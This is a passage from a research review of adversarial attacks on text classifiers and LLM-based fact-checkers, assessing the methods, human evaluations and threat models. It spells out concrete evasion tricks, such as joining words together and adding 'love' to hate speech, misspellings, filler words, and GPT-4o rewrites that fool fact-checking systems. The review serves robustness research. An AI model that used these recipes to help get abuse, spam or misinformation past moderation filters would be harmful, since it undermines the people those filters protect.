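One reason so few replacements pass is that the attacks have few good ones to choose from. PWWS usually picks a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, and the other attacks mostly consider words that aren't synonyms at all. Chiang and Lee also used WordNet to count how many of 30 candidates for each word were synonyms for the right sense. The average was 0.22 for the embedding space that TextFooler uses, so at least 78% of the words had no such synonym among their candidates. For BERT's suggestions, the average was 0.08 with the original word hidden and 0.14 with it visible.

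The attacks rely on filters to remove unsuitable substitutes. Chiang and Lee tested how well word similarity separates synonyms for the right sense of a word from other substitutes, using a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Word similarity scored 0.98 against antonyms, because the embedding space was designed to keep synonyms and antonyms apart. But it scored only 0.63 against synonyms for the wrong sense and 0.43 against other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend". A stricter threshold therefore removes antonyms but favours changes of word form, which are usually ungrammatical. The removal of antonyms may also explain why TextFooler keeps the label so much better than BAE, which has no word-similarity filter.

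The sentence filter did worse. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in each news article with random common words, and the average similarity stayed at about 0.80 or above. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms. Attacks often use a threshold of around 0.85 or lower, so this filter would let many of these changes through.

LanguageTool can't be relied on to catch wrong word forms either. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news articles in which it had found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs in each to an incorrect form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per article. Chiang and Lee also noticed that TFAdjusted, the stricter version of TextFooler, often makes such changes. Its apparently perfect record on grammar in the 2020 study is therefore partly due to LanguageTool missing these errors.

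### Whether BERT withstands real synonyms

Hauser and colleagues concluded that BERT is far more robust than the attack papers suggest. Their main evidence is what happened to TextFooler's success rate when they tightened its filters:

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | AG's News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88, compared with the previous altered version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
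| 0.5 | 0.88, compared with the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85, compared with the original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90, compared with the original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90, compared with the original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The first two rows differ only in which text the filter uses for comparison, and that difference lowered the success rate on AG's News by 60 points.

They also found that the attacks tend to introduce rare words. In AG's News, the median word that TextFooler replaced had appeared 736 times in BERT's training texts, and the median replacement 18 times. In Yelp reviews, the medians were 4,240 and 19. TextFooler may therefore work partly by giving the classifier words that were rare in its training texts, a milder form of what DeepWordBug did with unknown tokens.

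To test this, Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on texts in which they had randomly swapped important words for neighbours in the embedding space. TextFooler's success rate fell to 52.4% on AG's News and 29.8% on Yelp. They then had BERT classify eight randomly reworded copies of each text and combined the results, which lowered the rates to 3.9% and 4.4%. However, the attacker could not query this last step when building the texts, and the researchers acknowledge that an attack on the whole system has yet to be tried.

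Chiang and Lee's results imply that strict filters leave TextFooler with few synonyms and many changes of word form. When the attack fails, it may have had no suitable replacement to try, so the evidence doesn't establish that BERT is robust to real synonyms. A direct test would use only replacements that people had already approved.

### Texts altered by people

Researchers can also test whether good adversarial texts exist by having people write them. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) recruited 43 Mechanical Turk workers to attack RoBERTa on 170 IMDB reviews. The workers could replace single words but not add or delete any, and had to preserve the meaning and grammar. A web page highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier and showed how its confidence changed after each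 attempt.

In a practice task where the workers could ignore meaning and grammar, they fooled the classifier on 86% of reviews. When they had to respect both, they fooled it on 48.8%. Researchers with experience in the field did even worse.

A separate group of readers then rated the sentiment of the results. The fourth column below is the product of the second and third, and estimates the share of all reviews for which the attack found a valid change. It is approximate because the analysis left out texts that readers rated exactly neutral.

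| Attack | Success rate | Successes that kept the sentiment | Valid successes, share of all reviews | Queries per valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 11 |
| FGA | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| PSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |

People kept the original sentiment less often than any of the programs did, even though they had been told to keep it. Some of their attacks probably succeeded because they reversed the sentiment, since 90% of their failed attempts kept the original sentiment.

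BAE did far better here than in the later questionnaire, where readers gave only 55.4% of its texts the correct label. This is probably because IMDB reviews are long and BAE changed only about 4% of the words in its valid successes, so one reversed phrase had little effect on the overall sentiment. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies". Readers still gave the whole review the most negative rating possible, so the change is valid even though it reverses the meaning of the phrase.

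This also limits what one can conclude from the title *BERT is Robust!*. If the altered text only has to keep its label, TextFooler found a suitable change for about nine in ten of these long reviews. RoBERTa looks robust only if the text must also keep its meaning, which Mozes and colleagues didn't ask readers to judge.

They found no significant difference in naturalness between the people's valid successes and the programs', but fewer than 50 human texts were left by that stage, so the test could easily have missed one. They emphasise instead that people needed only 11 queries. That figure excludes the queries used to highlight the important words, one per word, or a couple of hundred for a typical IMDB review. People were still more efficient than most of the programs, but by less than it appears from the table. They took nearly two hours on average to complete the four reviews.

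A follow-up, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022), compared the replacement words chosen by people with those chosen by attack programs. People's replacements were closer in meaning to the original words than those of every program except the genetic attack. Like the programs, people tended to change the words that mattered most to the classifier.

### Using readers' ratings to guide an attack

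Like Morris and colleagues, Dyrmishi and colleagues asked readers to answer yes or no to whether a text seemed suspicious. Tonni and colleagues, in an article published in 2025, used graded ratings instead because some alterations look much worse than others. Changing "graced" to "gaced" in a film review might pass for a human typo, but TextFooler's version of the same review contains the phrase "usa childish comedies".

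The researchers used the ratings to train a model that predicts how suspicious a text will look, then added its scores to attack programs. In a small experiment, this produced texts that looked less suspicious. But an attack may fool this model, as it can fool the sentence filters, so people still need to rate the new texts.

Later that year, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, tested extra constraints meant to exclude particularly strange changes. In their human evaluation, the constraints did prevent especially odd texts.

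A change that looks natural can still distort the meaning. Lin and colleagues, in their work on automated peer review, show two alterations of a sentence about a model for "implicit relation discovery". TextFooler changed "model" to "paragon", which looks odd but barely affects the meaning. BERT-Attack's change of "implicit" to "explicit" reads naturally but reverses the technical claim.

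## What attackers need from an altered text, 2018–2026

Readers in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* were suspicious of most of the altered texts they saw, but this only matters to an attacker who needs to avoid suspicion. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which limits attackers face in practice. They had reviewed dozens of papers on defending classifiers, mostly of images. Nearly all allowed the attacker only small changes to an input someone else had chosen, and presented this as a security problem. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker's changes would have to be undetectable, and couldn't find a convincing example. One of the five researchers, Goodfellow, had helped popularise the small-change rule in 2014 as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate.

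They sorted the possible limits into five kinds:

| Limit | What the attacker may submit | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to people | Getting past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
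| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam and malware |
| No limit | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

People who watch the boxing match without paying want the attacker to succeed, so they put up with odd cropping or a thick border. A subtler change might keep the stream online for longer, but an attacker who can't make a subtle change will use an obvious one.

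Most experiments on text also require the attacking program to stay close to a text from a dataset, whereas a spammer can write a new advertisement or send several different ones. In the simplest version of this approach, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the classifier mislabels one. A defence that causes more mistakes on ordinary inputs makes this attack easier. Jones and colleagues' defence against misspellings would do so, because it lowered accuracy on normal text. Goodfellow partly disagreed with his four co-authors, arguing that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them.

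### Four attackers with different needs

Gilmer and colleagues wrote mainly about images and sound, but their categories work for text too.

A spammer can change anything in a message as long as it still carries the offer. Requiring the altered text to be valid doesn't guarantee that the offer remains, and requiring it to preserve the original meaning is stricter than necessary.

Someone posting hate speech also needs the victim to understand the insult. The insult still works if the victim can see that the spelling was changed to get past a filter.

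A fake review has to praise the product and look as if a customer wrote it, so two of the limits apply to it. It doesn't have to resemble any earlier review.

Like the audience for the boxing match, readers of the pirated document in Morris and colleagues' example don't mind alterations but want the original content. They might accept a few misspellings in a novel, but TextFooler's synonyms would spoil the writing they wanted to read.

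### Testing security claims on security tasks

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) made a similar argument about research on text in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*. They point out that researchers can use altered texts to expose security weaknesses, evaluate how a model handles unusual input, explain its decisions or create extra training data. Many papers mix these uses up by claiming to reveal a security risk and then testing on film reviews. Of the 11 earlier attack papers they list, only three included a task such as detecting fake news or hate speech.

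The Alignment Forum post *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models* makes much the same distinction for adversarial examples in general. Its author thinks experts usually know the difference but journalists and policymakers often miss it.

Each use calls for different rules. Training data should be of high quality, so it makes sense to keep the changes small. Someone trying to get an insult past a filter sees only whether the post appears, can't submit hundreds of versions and may know nothing about language technology. Chen and colleagues therefore treat small changes and fluent writing as less important than fooling the classifier, preserving the harmful content and using few queries.

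They also question the value of attacks that need confidence scores, arguing that a real attacker wouldn't have the scores and that a developer testing their own model could use its parameters instead. This slightly overstates the case, because Perspective and the other commercial services that TextBugger attacked did return scores.

### Advbench and a rule-based attack

Chen and colleagues assembled Advbench, ten datasets covering five tasks, to make security testing easier. Some fit their purpose better than others. One of the two misinformation datasets contrasts real news with openly satirical articles, whose writers aren't trying to evade anything. One of the two fake-review datasets uses Amazon's verification label to identify genuine reviews, though an unverified review can be honest.

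They also built ROCKET, a simple attack meant to imitate what ordinary people do. It adds words typical of harmless texts, then makes crude character edits until the label changes. It needs no synonym list or language model. They compared it with earlier attacks on BERT, letting every attack see only the predicted label. The DeepWordBug results in the table are for the OpenAttack library's version, with the higher of the two edit limits they tried.

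| Dataset | TextFooler success | BERT-Attack success | DeepWordBug success | ROCKET success | BERT-Attack queries | ROCKET queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUN (unreliable news) | 0.4% | 7.0% | 0.2% | 7.2% | 3,967 | 300 |
| SATNews (satire) | 2.9% | 30.6% | 1.9% | 4.4% | 5,102 | 324 |
| Amazon-LB (reviews) | 9.0% | 43.0% | 12.4% | 38.7% | 1,625 | 219 |
| CGFake (computer-written reviews) | 18.2% | 94.6% | 68.8% | 97.2% | 401 | 37 |
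| HSOL (offensive tweets) | 10.4% | 56.8% | 85.4% | 72.4% | 139 | 19 |
| Jigsaw2018 (toxic comments) | 12.5% | 40.4% | 57.6% | 64.2% | 451 | 79 |
| SpamAssassin (spam) | 0.2% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 4,336 | 60 |
| Enron (spam) | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 2,955 | 57 |
| EDENCE (sensitive information) | 23.9% | 90.3% | 79.9% | 84.5% | 141 | 21 |
| FAS (sensitive information) | 17.4% | 92.4% | 77.6% | 82.0% | 306 | 53 |

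Chen and colleagues conclude that ROCKET is the best attack overall. It had the highest success rate on only four of the ten datasets, while BERT-Attack had the highest on five, but ROCKET used far fewer queries than BERT-Attack and kept more of the harmful content. Three people judged samples of altered texts from two of the tasks, on a scale where 2 meant the harmful content had fully survived. On toxic comments, ROCKET averaged 1.98, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-Attack 0.35. The low scores for TextFooler and BERT-Attack make sense, because an attack that replaces the most important words in an insult is likely to replace the insult itself. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that attacks on toxicity detectors often produce invalid or ambiguous texts. Qi worked on both *TaeBench* and DeepWordBug.

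The comparison puts the older attacks at a disadvantage because they rank words by drops in confidence, which an attacker with label-only access can't see. The low success rates therefore confirm that these attacks depend on confidence scores, but they don't measure how well a good label-only attack would do. Researchers had already published some label-only attacks, and Chen and colleagues cite one but didn't test any.

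Spam was the hardest task for every attack, with no success rate above 6.5% on either spam dataset. DeepWordBug had done well against an LSTM on Enron in 2018 but never succeeded against BERT there. Several things had changed between the two tests. BERT does not map ordinary misspellings to an unknown token, the attack had no scores to guide it, and the library version of the attack differs from the original.

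### How much filler the attack adds

Chen and colleagues give the example of an offensive post that mentions a toaster. PWWS changed "toaster" to "wassailer". The researchers' imitation of a real attacker put a space in the swear word and added "peace" three times at the end, which seems much more like what a person would do.

In the experiments, however, ROCKET added "peace" 180 times. The tweets in HSOL average 14 words, so the filler was about 13 times as long as the message. The recorded edit distances average 1,083 characters, close to the 1,080 in 180 copies of a five-letter word and a space. The filler alone was nearly four times the 280 characters that Twitter then allowed in an ordinary post, so most of these texts were too long to post there.

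This also helps explain the spam results. The attack added only 40 symbols to emails averaging about 300 words, so the filler made up a much smaller share of the text.

A language model rated the altered tweets as more fluent than the originals. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because such models have learned from a lot of informal writing, but a simpler explanation is that a long run of one word is very easy to predict. They also tried a defence that replaces suspiciously rare words with common ones. On HSOL, it restored 85% of TextFooler's successful texts but only 13% of ROCKET's. They take this as a sign that defences need to improve against practical attacks, but deleting repeated words would probably have undone much of the damage.

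### When it matters that readers notice

Chen and colleagues argue that attackers don't need to hide their changes. Dyrmishi and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that because hate speech, spam, phishing and fake news are all meant for people, an altered text has to convince its readers as well as fool the classifier. Their example is an altered news story that mentions a "Donald Hobo", which few readers would believe.

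The two positions overlap. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent, and Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria depend on the threat model. Both require the altered text to keep its harmful content. They disagree about whether readers may notice the alteration, and the answer depends on whether the text has to deceive those readers.

Chen and colleagues are right about hate speech. A person who reads "st.upid" in a comment is still insulted, and though they may well notice the full stop, they will take it for a deliberate trick by the writer. The naturalness test, which checks whether a computer has altered the text, has little to do with the harm. Chen and colleagues are also right about the pirated document, though its readers need much more of the original meaning than the victim of an insult does.

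Dyrmishi and colleagues are right about fake reviews, and the Advbench results illustrate why. DeepWordBug's altered reviews scored a perfect 2.00 for preserving harmful content, even at the higher edit limit. The judges were asked whether the review was still fake, and a garbled fake review still is, but it is useless because shoppers are unlikely to trust it. The same is true of a garbled phishing email that claims to come from a bank, and of most garbled false news.

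Advertising spam lies somewhere in between. Recipients often know that it is spam, so an odd spelling tells them nothing new, but it may put off some of the few people who would have replied. A spammer can accept that loss if many more messages get through.

*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) warns that robustness to rare, unnatural text may be a poor guide to how a model performs in realistic conditions. It makes an exception for cases where attackers have enough motive to look for rare inputs, such as to evade fake news detection.

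### Simple tricks against hate-speech detectors

In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tested how well crude changes to a text could fool hate-speech detectors. They rebuilt seven detectors from four earlier papers, two that worked on characters and five that worked on words. The attacker couldn't see inside the models and could use only simple methods, such as typos, changes to the spacing and extra harmless words.

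Attackers who add words exploit an asymmetry that Gröndahl and colleagues describe. Adding hateful words to an ordinary comment makes it hateful, but adding friendly words to a hateful comment doesn't make it friendly. The good-word attack on spam filters relied on the same asymmetry. With film reviews, however, enough added praise can turn a negative review into a mixed or positive one. Experimenters who test only on sentiment therefore have to exclude one of the easiest attacks, which is a good reason to test security claims on security tasks.

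Their strongest attack removed the spaces from a comment and added the word "love". They measured the effect with F1, a score that combines the share of hateful comments a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that catches nothing scores 0. The five word-based detectors had scored between 0.36 and 0.79, and all fell to 0.01 or below. The two character-based ones fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. (The table's caption describes these as averages over both classes, but the scores for the character-based detectors match those given elsewhere for hate speech alone.)

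A word-based detector treats a comment without spaces as a single unknown token, so it can judge the comment only by the added word. Retraining on altered comments couldn't fix this, because each joined-up comment is a new unknown word. Retraining did help against other alterations. When the attacker added common words from ordinary comments, one LSTM's score fell from 0.70 to 0.15, and retraining brought it back to 0.69. For the character-based detectors, the researchers could remove the spaces from all text, both in training and in use, which lowered scores by no more than 0.03.

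One of the detectors had learned to associate the unknown token with ordinary speech. In the Enron emails, the token was a sign of spam, so a misspelling that helps abuse evade detection can make spam easier to catch.

Gröndahl and colleagues also retested Perspective on the nine phrases that Hosseini and colleagues had altered by hand a year earlier. The original phrases now had an average toxicity score of 94%. With the old misspellings the average was 72%, compared with 14% in 2017, so Google had evidently improved the service. Removing the spaces and adding "love" lowered the average to 34%, and every phrase fell below 40%, the level under which Perspective described a comment as unlikely to seem toxic. Eight of the nine altered phrases scored either 35% or 37%, although the insults were quite different, as one would expect if the score depended on little except the word "love".

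The researchers argue that readers can work out where the spaces belong, but they didn't test this on people. Their claim is plausible for a short insult but less so for a long comment. Perspective also made the opposite error. Adding a swear word to "You are great" raised its score from 3% to 82%, which again suggests it relied on individual words.

### How people evade filters in practice

There is some evidence that real attackers use such tricks. Gilmer and colleagues cite Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who identified deliberate misspelling as a common way to get past spam filters and designed a classifier to withstand it. Chen and colleagues print five posts from Chinese social media, several of which replace characters with others that look or sound similar. One post makes a small good-word attack by adding irrelevant words about healthy teeth and swollen gums to an advertisement for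 a website with a celebrity's private photos.

Some people evade filters without meaning harm. According to *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022), political activists in China have got past keyword filters on the social network Weibo by replacing censored words with homophones, which sound the same but are written differently. Readers have to recognise the substitution to understand the message, so the activists need a change that readers will notice.

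None of these examples involves replacing words with synonyms from an embedding space. But the examples don't reliably show how common each method is, because people collect the evasions they can recognise, and a post that someone had fluently reworded to get past a filter would look like any other post.

### Paraphrase networks

A program that rewrites whole sentences can avoid the stiffness of word-by-word substitution. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues built an early one in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (2018). To get the millions of pairs of English sentences with the same meaning that they needed, they took a collection of English texts with Czech translations and machine-translated the Czech back into English. A parser then labelled the grammatical structure of both sentences in each pair.

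From these pairs, a neural network learned to rewrite a sentence to fit a requested structure, such as a question or a sentence that opens with a subordinate clause. The program works in two steps:

1. The user supplies a sentence and a template that describes only the top levels of the new structure. One network fills in the rest of the structure.
2. A second network writes a sentence with that structure and, ideally, the original meaning.

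It paraphrased "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" as "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief". With an unsuitable template, it produced "look at the time the thief comes", which means something else.

Iyyer and colleagues attacked classifiers by rewriting each text with ten random templates and counting a success if the classifier mislabelled any of the rewrites. The attack needs only the classifier's labels and about ten queries per text. It fooled LSTMs for sentiment and entailment on many more texts than ordinary back-translation did.

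They also had people rate 100 paraphrases, three raters for each. The raters judged the output a grammatical paraphrase about 62% of the time, an ungrammatical one 19% of the time and not a paraphrase 18% of the time. Back-translation did about equally well. But these were ordinary outputs, and the ones that fool a classifier are likely to be worse. Suppose that 18% of rewrites change the meaning, and that the classifier changes its label on half of those but on only 3% of the faithful ones. Then the label changes on about 11.5% of all rewrites, made up of 9% that are unfaithful and 2.5% that are faithful. Nearly four fifths of the apparent successes would be bad paraphrases, even though 82% of all the rewrites were faithful.

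In 2022, Chen and colleagues thought real attackers were unlikely to paraphrase, because paraphrasing required a special model. That objection no longer holds, since anyone can now ask a chatbot to reword a text.

### Scoring attacks on misinformation detectors

Much of the later work on rewriting concerns misinformation. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) introduced BODEGA, a shared set of tests for attacks on classifiers that judge whether a text is credible. It covers propaganda, false claims, rumours on Twitter and extremely partisan news. Each altered text gets a score:

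BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the classifier changed its label and 0 if it didn't. A neural network called BLEURT estimates how similar the original and altered texts are in meaning, and character similarity comes from edit distance. Both similarity scores lie between 0 and 1.

The last factor, character similarity, puts rewriting at a disadvantage. If two texts both fool the classifier, a misspelled version with a semantic similarity of 0.80 and a character similarity of 0.95 scores 0.76, while a good paraphrase with 0.90 and 0.40 scores only 0.36, although it keeps more of the meaning and looks more natural. Someone spreading a rumour has no reason to prefer the misspelled version, because readers never see the original wording. Character similarity offers only a little protection if BLEURT misjudges the meaning, because edit distance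 is a poor guide to meaning.

The score influenced researchers' goals. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an entry in a public competition based on BODEGA, whose tasks included propaganda and COVID-19 misinformation. Competitors had to alter texts slightly while preserving their meaning, and this team combined several attack methods to maximize its score.

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) used BODEGA to test TREPAT, a method that starts from a language model's rewrites of a text and searches among them. TREPAT still needs the classifier's confidence scores. The targets included BERT and the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Google's open language model.

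Spam has received less attention, although *Q-FAKER* (2025), which covers an attack that never queries the target, includes it among four Advbench tasks.

### Rewriting claims to fool fact-checkers

In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker much less information. They targeted four systems that check a claim by looking for evidence and comparing the claim with it. The attacker had ten queries per claim and learned only whether the system judged the claim true or false.

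Bethany and colleagues tested an attack on 500 political claims that the fact-checking website PolitiFact had rated. One copy of GPT-4o rewrote each claim. If the attempt failed, a second copy analyzed why and revised the instructions for the next one. The researchers also tried four older attacks, including TextFooler and DeepWordBug.

| System | Accuracy before attack | Best older attack | Rewriting, fixed instructions | Rewriting, revised instructions | After simplifying the text |
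|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 1.2% | 14.6% | 20.0% | 10.4% |
| ICL | 71.2% | 3.9% | 20.1% | 30.4% | 10.6% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 2.2% | 35.9% | 40.3% | 20.8% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 26.6% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 58.3% |

Rewrites succeeded almost every time against ClaimBuster, an older system that matches keywords. That success rate overstates how well the attack works, because the researchers counted "not enough information" as a wrong answer, and a rewrite could produce that answer just by making the search fail.

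The other three systems use language models and live web searches, and rewriting did far better against them than the older attacks did. But the older attacks need confidence scores, so they couldn't query these systems. Bethany and colleagues instead built the altered texts against a substitute model, then tried them on the real systems. They also allowed ten queries, too few for TextFooler even to rank the words in most claims. They acknowledge the unequal access, but argue that the version with fixed instructions proves that rewriting itself accounts for most of the gap. That version can't prove this, because it also queried the real target.

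The systems' accuracy before the attack raises another doubt. About 85% of the claims in the dataset are false, so a program that called every claim false would be about as accurate as Perplexity, which barely beat that figure, and more accurate than the other systems. If a system makes many mistakes anyway, ten attempts will often find one. If each rewrite had an independent 5% chance of getting a wrong answer, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, which is about the rate for Verifact. Submitting the unaltered claim ten times would have been a useful comparison, since systems that rely on live searches and language models may not always give the same answer.

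The attack costs 30 to 50 cents per claim, which a determined propagandist could afford. But most propagandists would only need to make false claims look true, and Bethany and colleagues report a single success rate that also covers making true claims look false.

As a defence, the researchers had GPT-4o simplify each text before the system checked it, which cut the attack success rate by 40% to 65%. A new attack on the combined system would be a harder test, as it was for Pruthi and colleagues' retrained classifier. The researchers also told GPT-4o to remove ambiguous qualifiers, which could change the meaning of an honest claim that needed one.

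### Whether the rewrites keep their meaning

In 2020, Morris and colleagues left open how well BERT would withstand careful paraphrases. Rewriting with a language model largely solves one problem they had found with synonym attacks, bad grammar. Successful rewrites of PolitiFact claims were more predictable to a language model than the originals, which is at least consistent with fluent writing. They were also longer, averaging between 132 and 159 characters compared with 103 for the originals, and harder to read, at a college reading level rather than about eighth grade.

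Preserving meaning is still difficult. The successful rewrites contained more words like "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". Bethany and colleagues class these as changes of style, but in a factual claim they can change the meaning. "The law raised taxes" may be false while "the law might have raised taxes" is defensible, and "the law reportedly raised taxes" is true if someone reported it. A fact-checker that changes its verdict after such an edit may be correctly judging a different claim.

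Bethany and colleagues required every rewrite to meet thresholds on two similarity scores and pass a check by GPT-4o that its main assertion was unchanged. GPT-4o had also written the rewrites, so it may have missed its own errors. They set the thresholds using human judgements of 200 pairs, but those weren't the texts that later fooled the systems. Nobody rated the final rewrites, and they say this remains to be done.

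The question from 2020 is therefore still open for these systems. To answer it, people would have to compare each successful rewrite with its original and decide whether the same evidence would settle both. For BERT-style classifiers, researchers could do the same with rewrites that readers had approved before they were tested on the classifier, which would avoid selecting bad paraphrases.

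## From many queries to none, 2020–2026

Most synonym attacks need the classifier's confidence scores for many versions of a text, often hundreds. A deployed service may hide these scores, limit queries, charge for them, or detect the hundreds of nearly identical texts. Papers on attacks with few queries usually assume that these four obstacles exist, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

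### How real the obstacles are

The services that *TextBugger* attacked in 2018 returned confidence scores, so *TextHoaxer*'s claim that people who use a deployed model can't see its confidence in each label isn't true of every service. *Q-FAKER* argues more convincingly that a classifier usually works inside a larger system. Someone who sends an email or posts a comment sees only what the service does with it, and even that may not reveal the label.

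Ye and colleagues also state that deployed systems usually restrict queries, but they give no example. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), however, reports a live test of three attacks on Amazon's sentiment service, with a budget of 2,000 queries for each of 20 film reviews, and Amazon evidently let the attacks finish. They took between 5.7 and 9.3 minutes per review, or about four to six queries a second if they used the whole budget. But a company that sells access by the query gains from allowing so many, whereas an email provider has no such reason to let one account test 2,000 versions of an advertisement.

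*A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (Li and Yang, 2022) estimates that altering one text would cost between 50 cents and a dollar at Google's prices. The estimate assumes 1,000 queries of 500 characters each, but a typical IMDB review is more than twice that long. Someone who needs to get one text past a filter could easily afford this, but a spammer who needed a thousand different messages would pay $500 to $1,000, which might be more than the messages earn.

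The evidence on detection is the weakest. Li and Yang compare the queries to a denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with requests, and expect the owner to become suspicious. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BufferSearch*, warn that monitoring software could easily catch the attacker, but neither paper tests such software.

### An attack that sees only labels

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, built a synonym attack that needs only the classifier's predicted labels, not its scores. They describe it as the first label-only attack on text, although Lowd and Meek's search for good words and Iyyer and colleagues' paraphrases had also needed only labels.

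Changing one word rarely changes the label, so a label-only attacker can't rank the words first, as TextFooler does. This program instead gets a wrong label by making many changes and then undoes as much of the damage as it can:

1. **Replace words at random.** The program picks 30% of the positions in the text. It replaces the word at each one with a random choice from its 50 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space, keeping the same part of speech, and stops as soon as the label changes.
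2. **Restore the originals.** It puts back each original word on its own and checks whether the label is still wrong. It ranks the words that pass by how similar the text would then be to the original, and restores them in that order until the next one would bring back the correct label.
3. **Find closer wording.** For each remaining replacement, it tries the original word again and then the other synonyms. Among the versions that still get the wrong label, it keeps the one most similar to the original. A genetic algorithm combines the results for up to 100 rounds.

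Unlike Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack, this attack selects versions of the text by how close they are to the original. The attacker can measure this locally with Universal Sentence Encoder and needs to query the classifier only to check that the label is still wrong.

In an invented example, a classifier labels "the story is slow, the jokes are stale and the ending feels clumsy" negative. The program changes "jokes" to "gags", "stale" to "antiquated" and "clumsy" to "awkward", and the label becomes positive. Restoring "stale" makes it negative again, but restoring "jokes" or "clumsy" alone doesn't. The program restores "jokes" but keeps "awkward", because restoring "clumsy" as well would undo the attack. It then replaces "antiquated" with "dated", which is closer to "stale" and keeps the label positive. The final version reads "the story is slow, the jokes are dated and the ending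 feels awkward".

On IMDB reviews, the label-only attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 1.1% by changing 3.1% of the words. TextFooler, which uses the model's scores, had reduced it to 13.6% by changing 6.1%. The label-only attack did better despite having less information, probably in part because its constraints are looser. TextFooler rejects any text whose similarity to the original is below a threshold, equivalent to about 0.84. The label-only attack tries to maximize similarity but sets no minimum, and only requires that no more than a quarter of the words change. Its altered texts had an average similarity of 0.89 on IMDB, but only 0.67 on one-sentence film reviews and 0.45 on SNLI, the entailment dataset. TextFooler's filter would probably have rejected many of these.

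One of the attacks that Maheshwary and colleagues present as a success changed the correct answer. The first sentence says that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away, and the second that a 90-minute journey could take us to larger ski resorts. The attack changed "ski" to "skating" in the second sentence, and BERT correctly judged that it no longer followed from the first. Such cases may be uncommon, since people gave 92% of the altered SNLI texts and 96% of the altered IMDB reviews their original label.

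### What a query budget buys

Maheshwary and colleagues didn't report how many queries their attack used. The number could be large, because testing 50 synonyms in each of 30 versions takes 1,500 queries, and the program may run many rounds.

TextHoaxer, the program that Ye and colleagues built, works on a single version of the text instead of a population. It describes each replacement by pᵢ, the new word's embedding minus the original's, and tries to

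minimise −S(x, x′) + 0.1 Σ‖pᵢ‖² + 0.1 Σ|γᵢ| subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here S is the similarity between the original text x and the altered text x′, f is the predicted label and γᵢ is the size of the change to word i. The second term favours replacements close to the original word. The third pushes small changes to zero, which restores the original word. The program can't calculate a gradient from labels, so it nudges the embeddings in a random direction and converts the result back into words that still fool the classifier. If the new text is closer to the original, it moves further that way, and if not, it moves the opposite way.

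Ye and colleagues compared six attacks with a budget of 1,000 queries, starting them all from the same randomly altered text. Their success rates were therefore identical, with BERT's accuracy falling to between 0.1% and 5.2% on the five classification datasets. The attacks differed only in how well they repaired the text. On one-sentence film reviews, TextHoaxer left 11.9% of the words changed, compared with 14.5% for the 2020 label-only attack. People who ranked the six versions of each text by similarity to the original barely noticed the improvement. Those two attacks tied for first with an average rank of 3.39, and the worst attack averaged 3.67.

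TextHacker, by Yu and colleagues, gets more information from each label. Changing a word in an unaltered text rarely changes the label, so it reveals little. But when a text is only just misclassified, changing one word often brings back the correct label, which shows that the word mattered. TextHacker keeps a weight for every possible replacement. When it swaps one replacement for another and the label stays wrong, it adds 0.5 to the new word's weight and subtracts 1 from the old one's. If the correct label returns, it does the reverse. Positions with a low total weight probably don't matter, so TextHacker tries to restore their original words first.

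Yu and colleagues tested the three label-only attacks on BERT with fixed budgets:

| Dataset | Query budget | 2020 label-only attack | TextHoaxer | TextHacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 2,000 | 54.7% | 52.0% | 63.2% |
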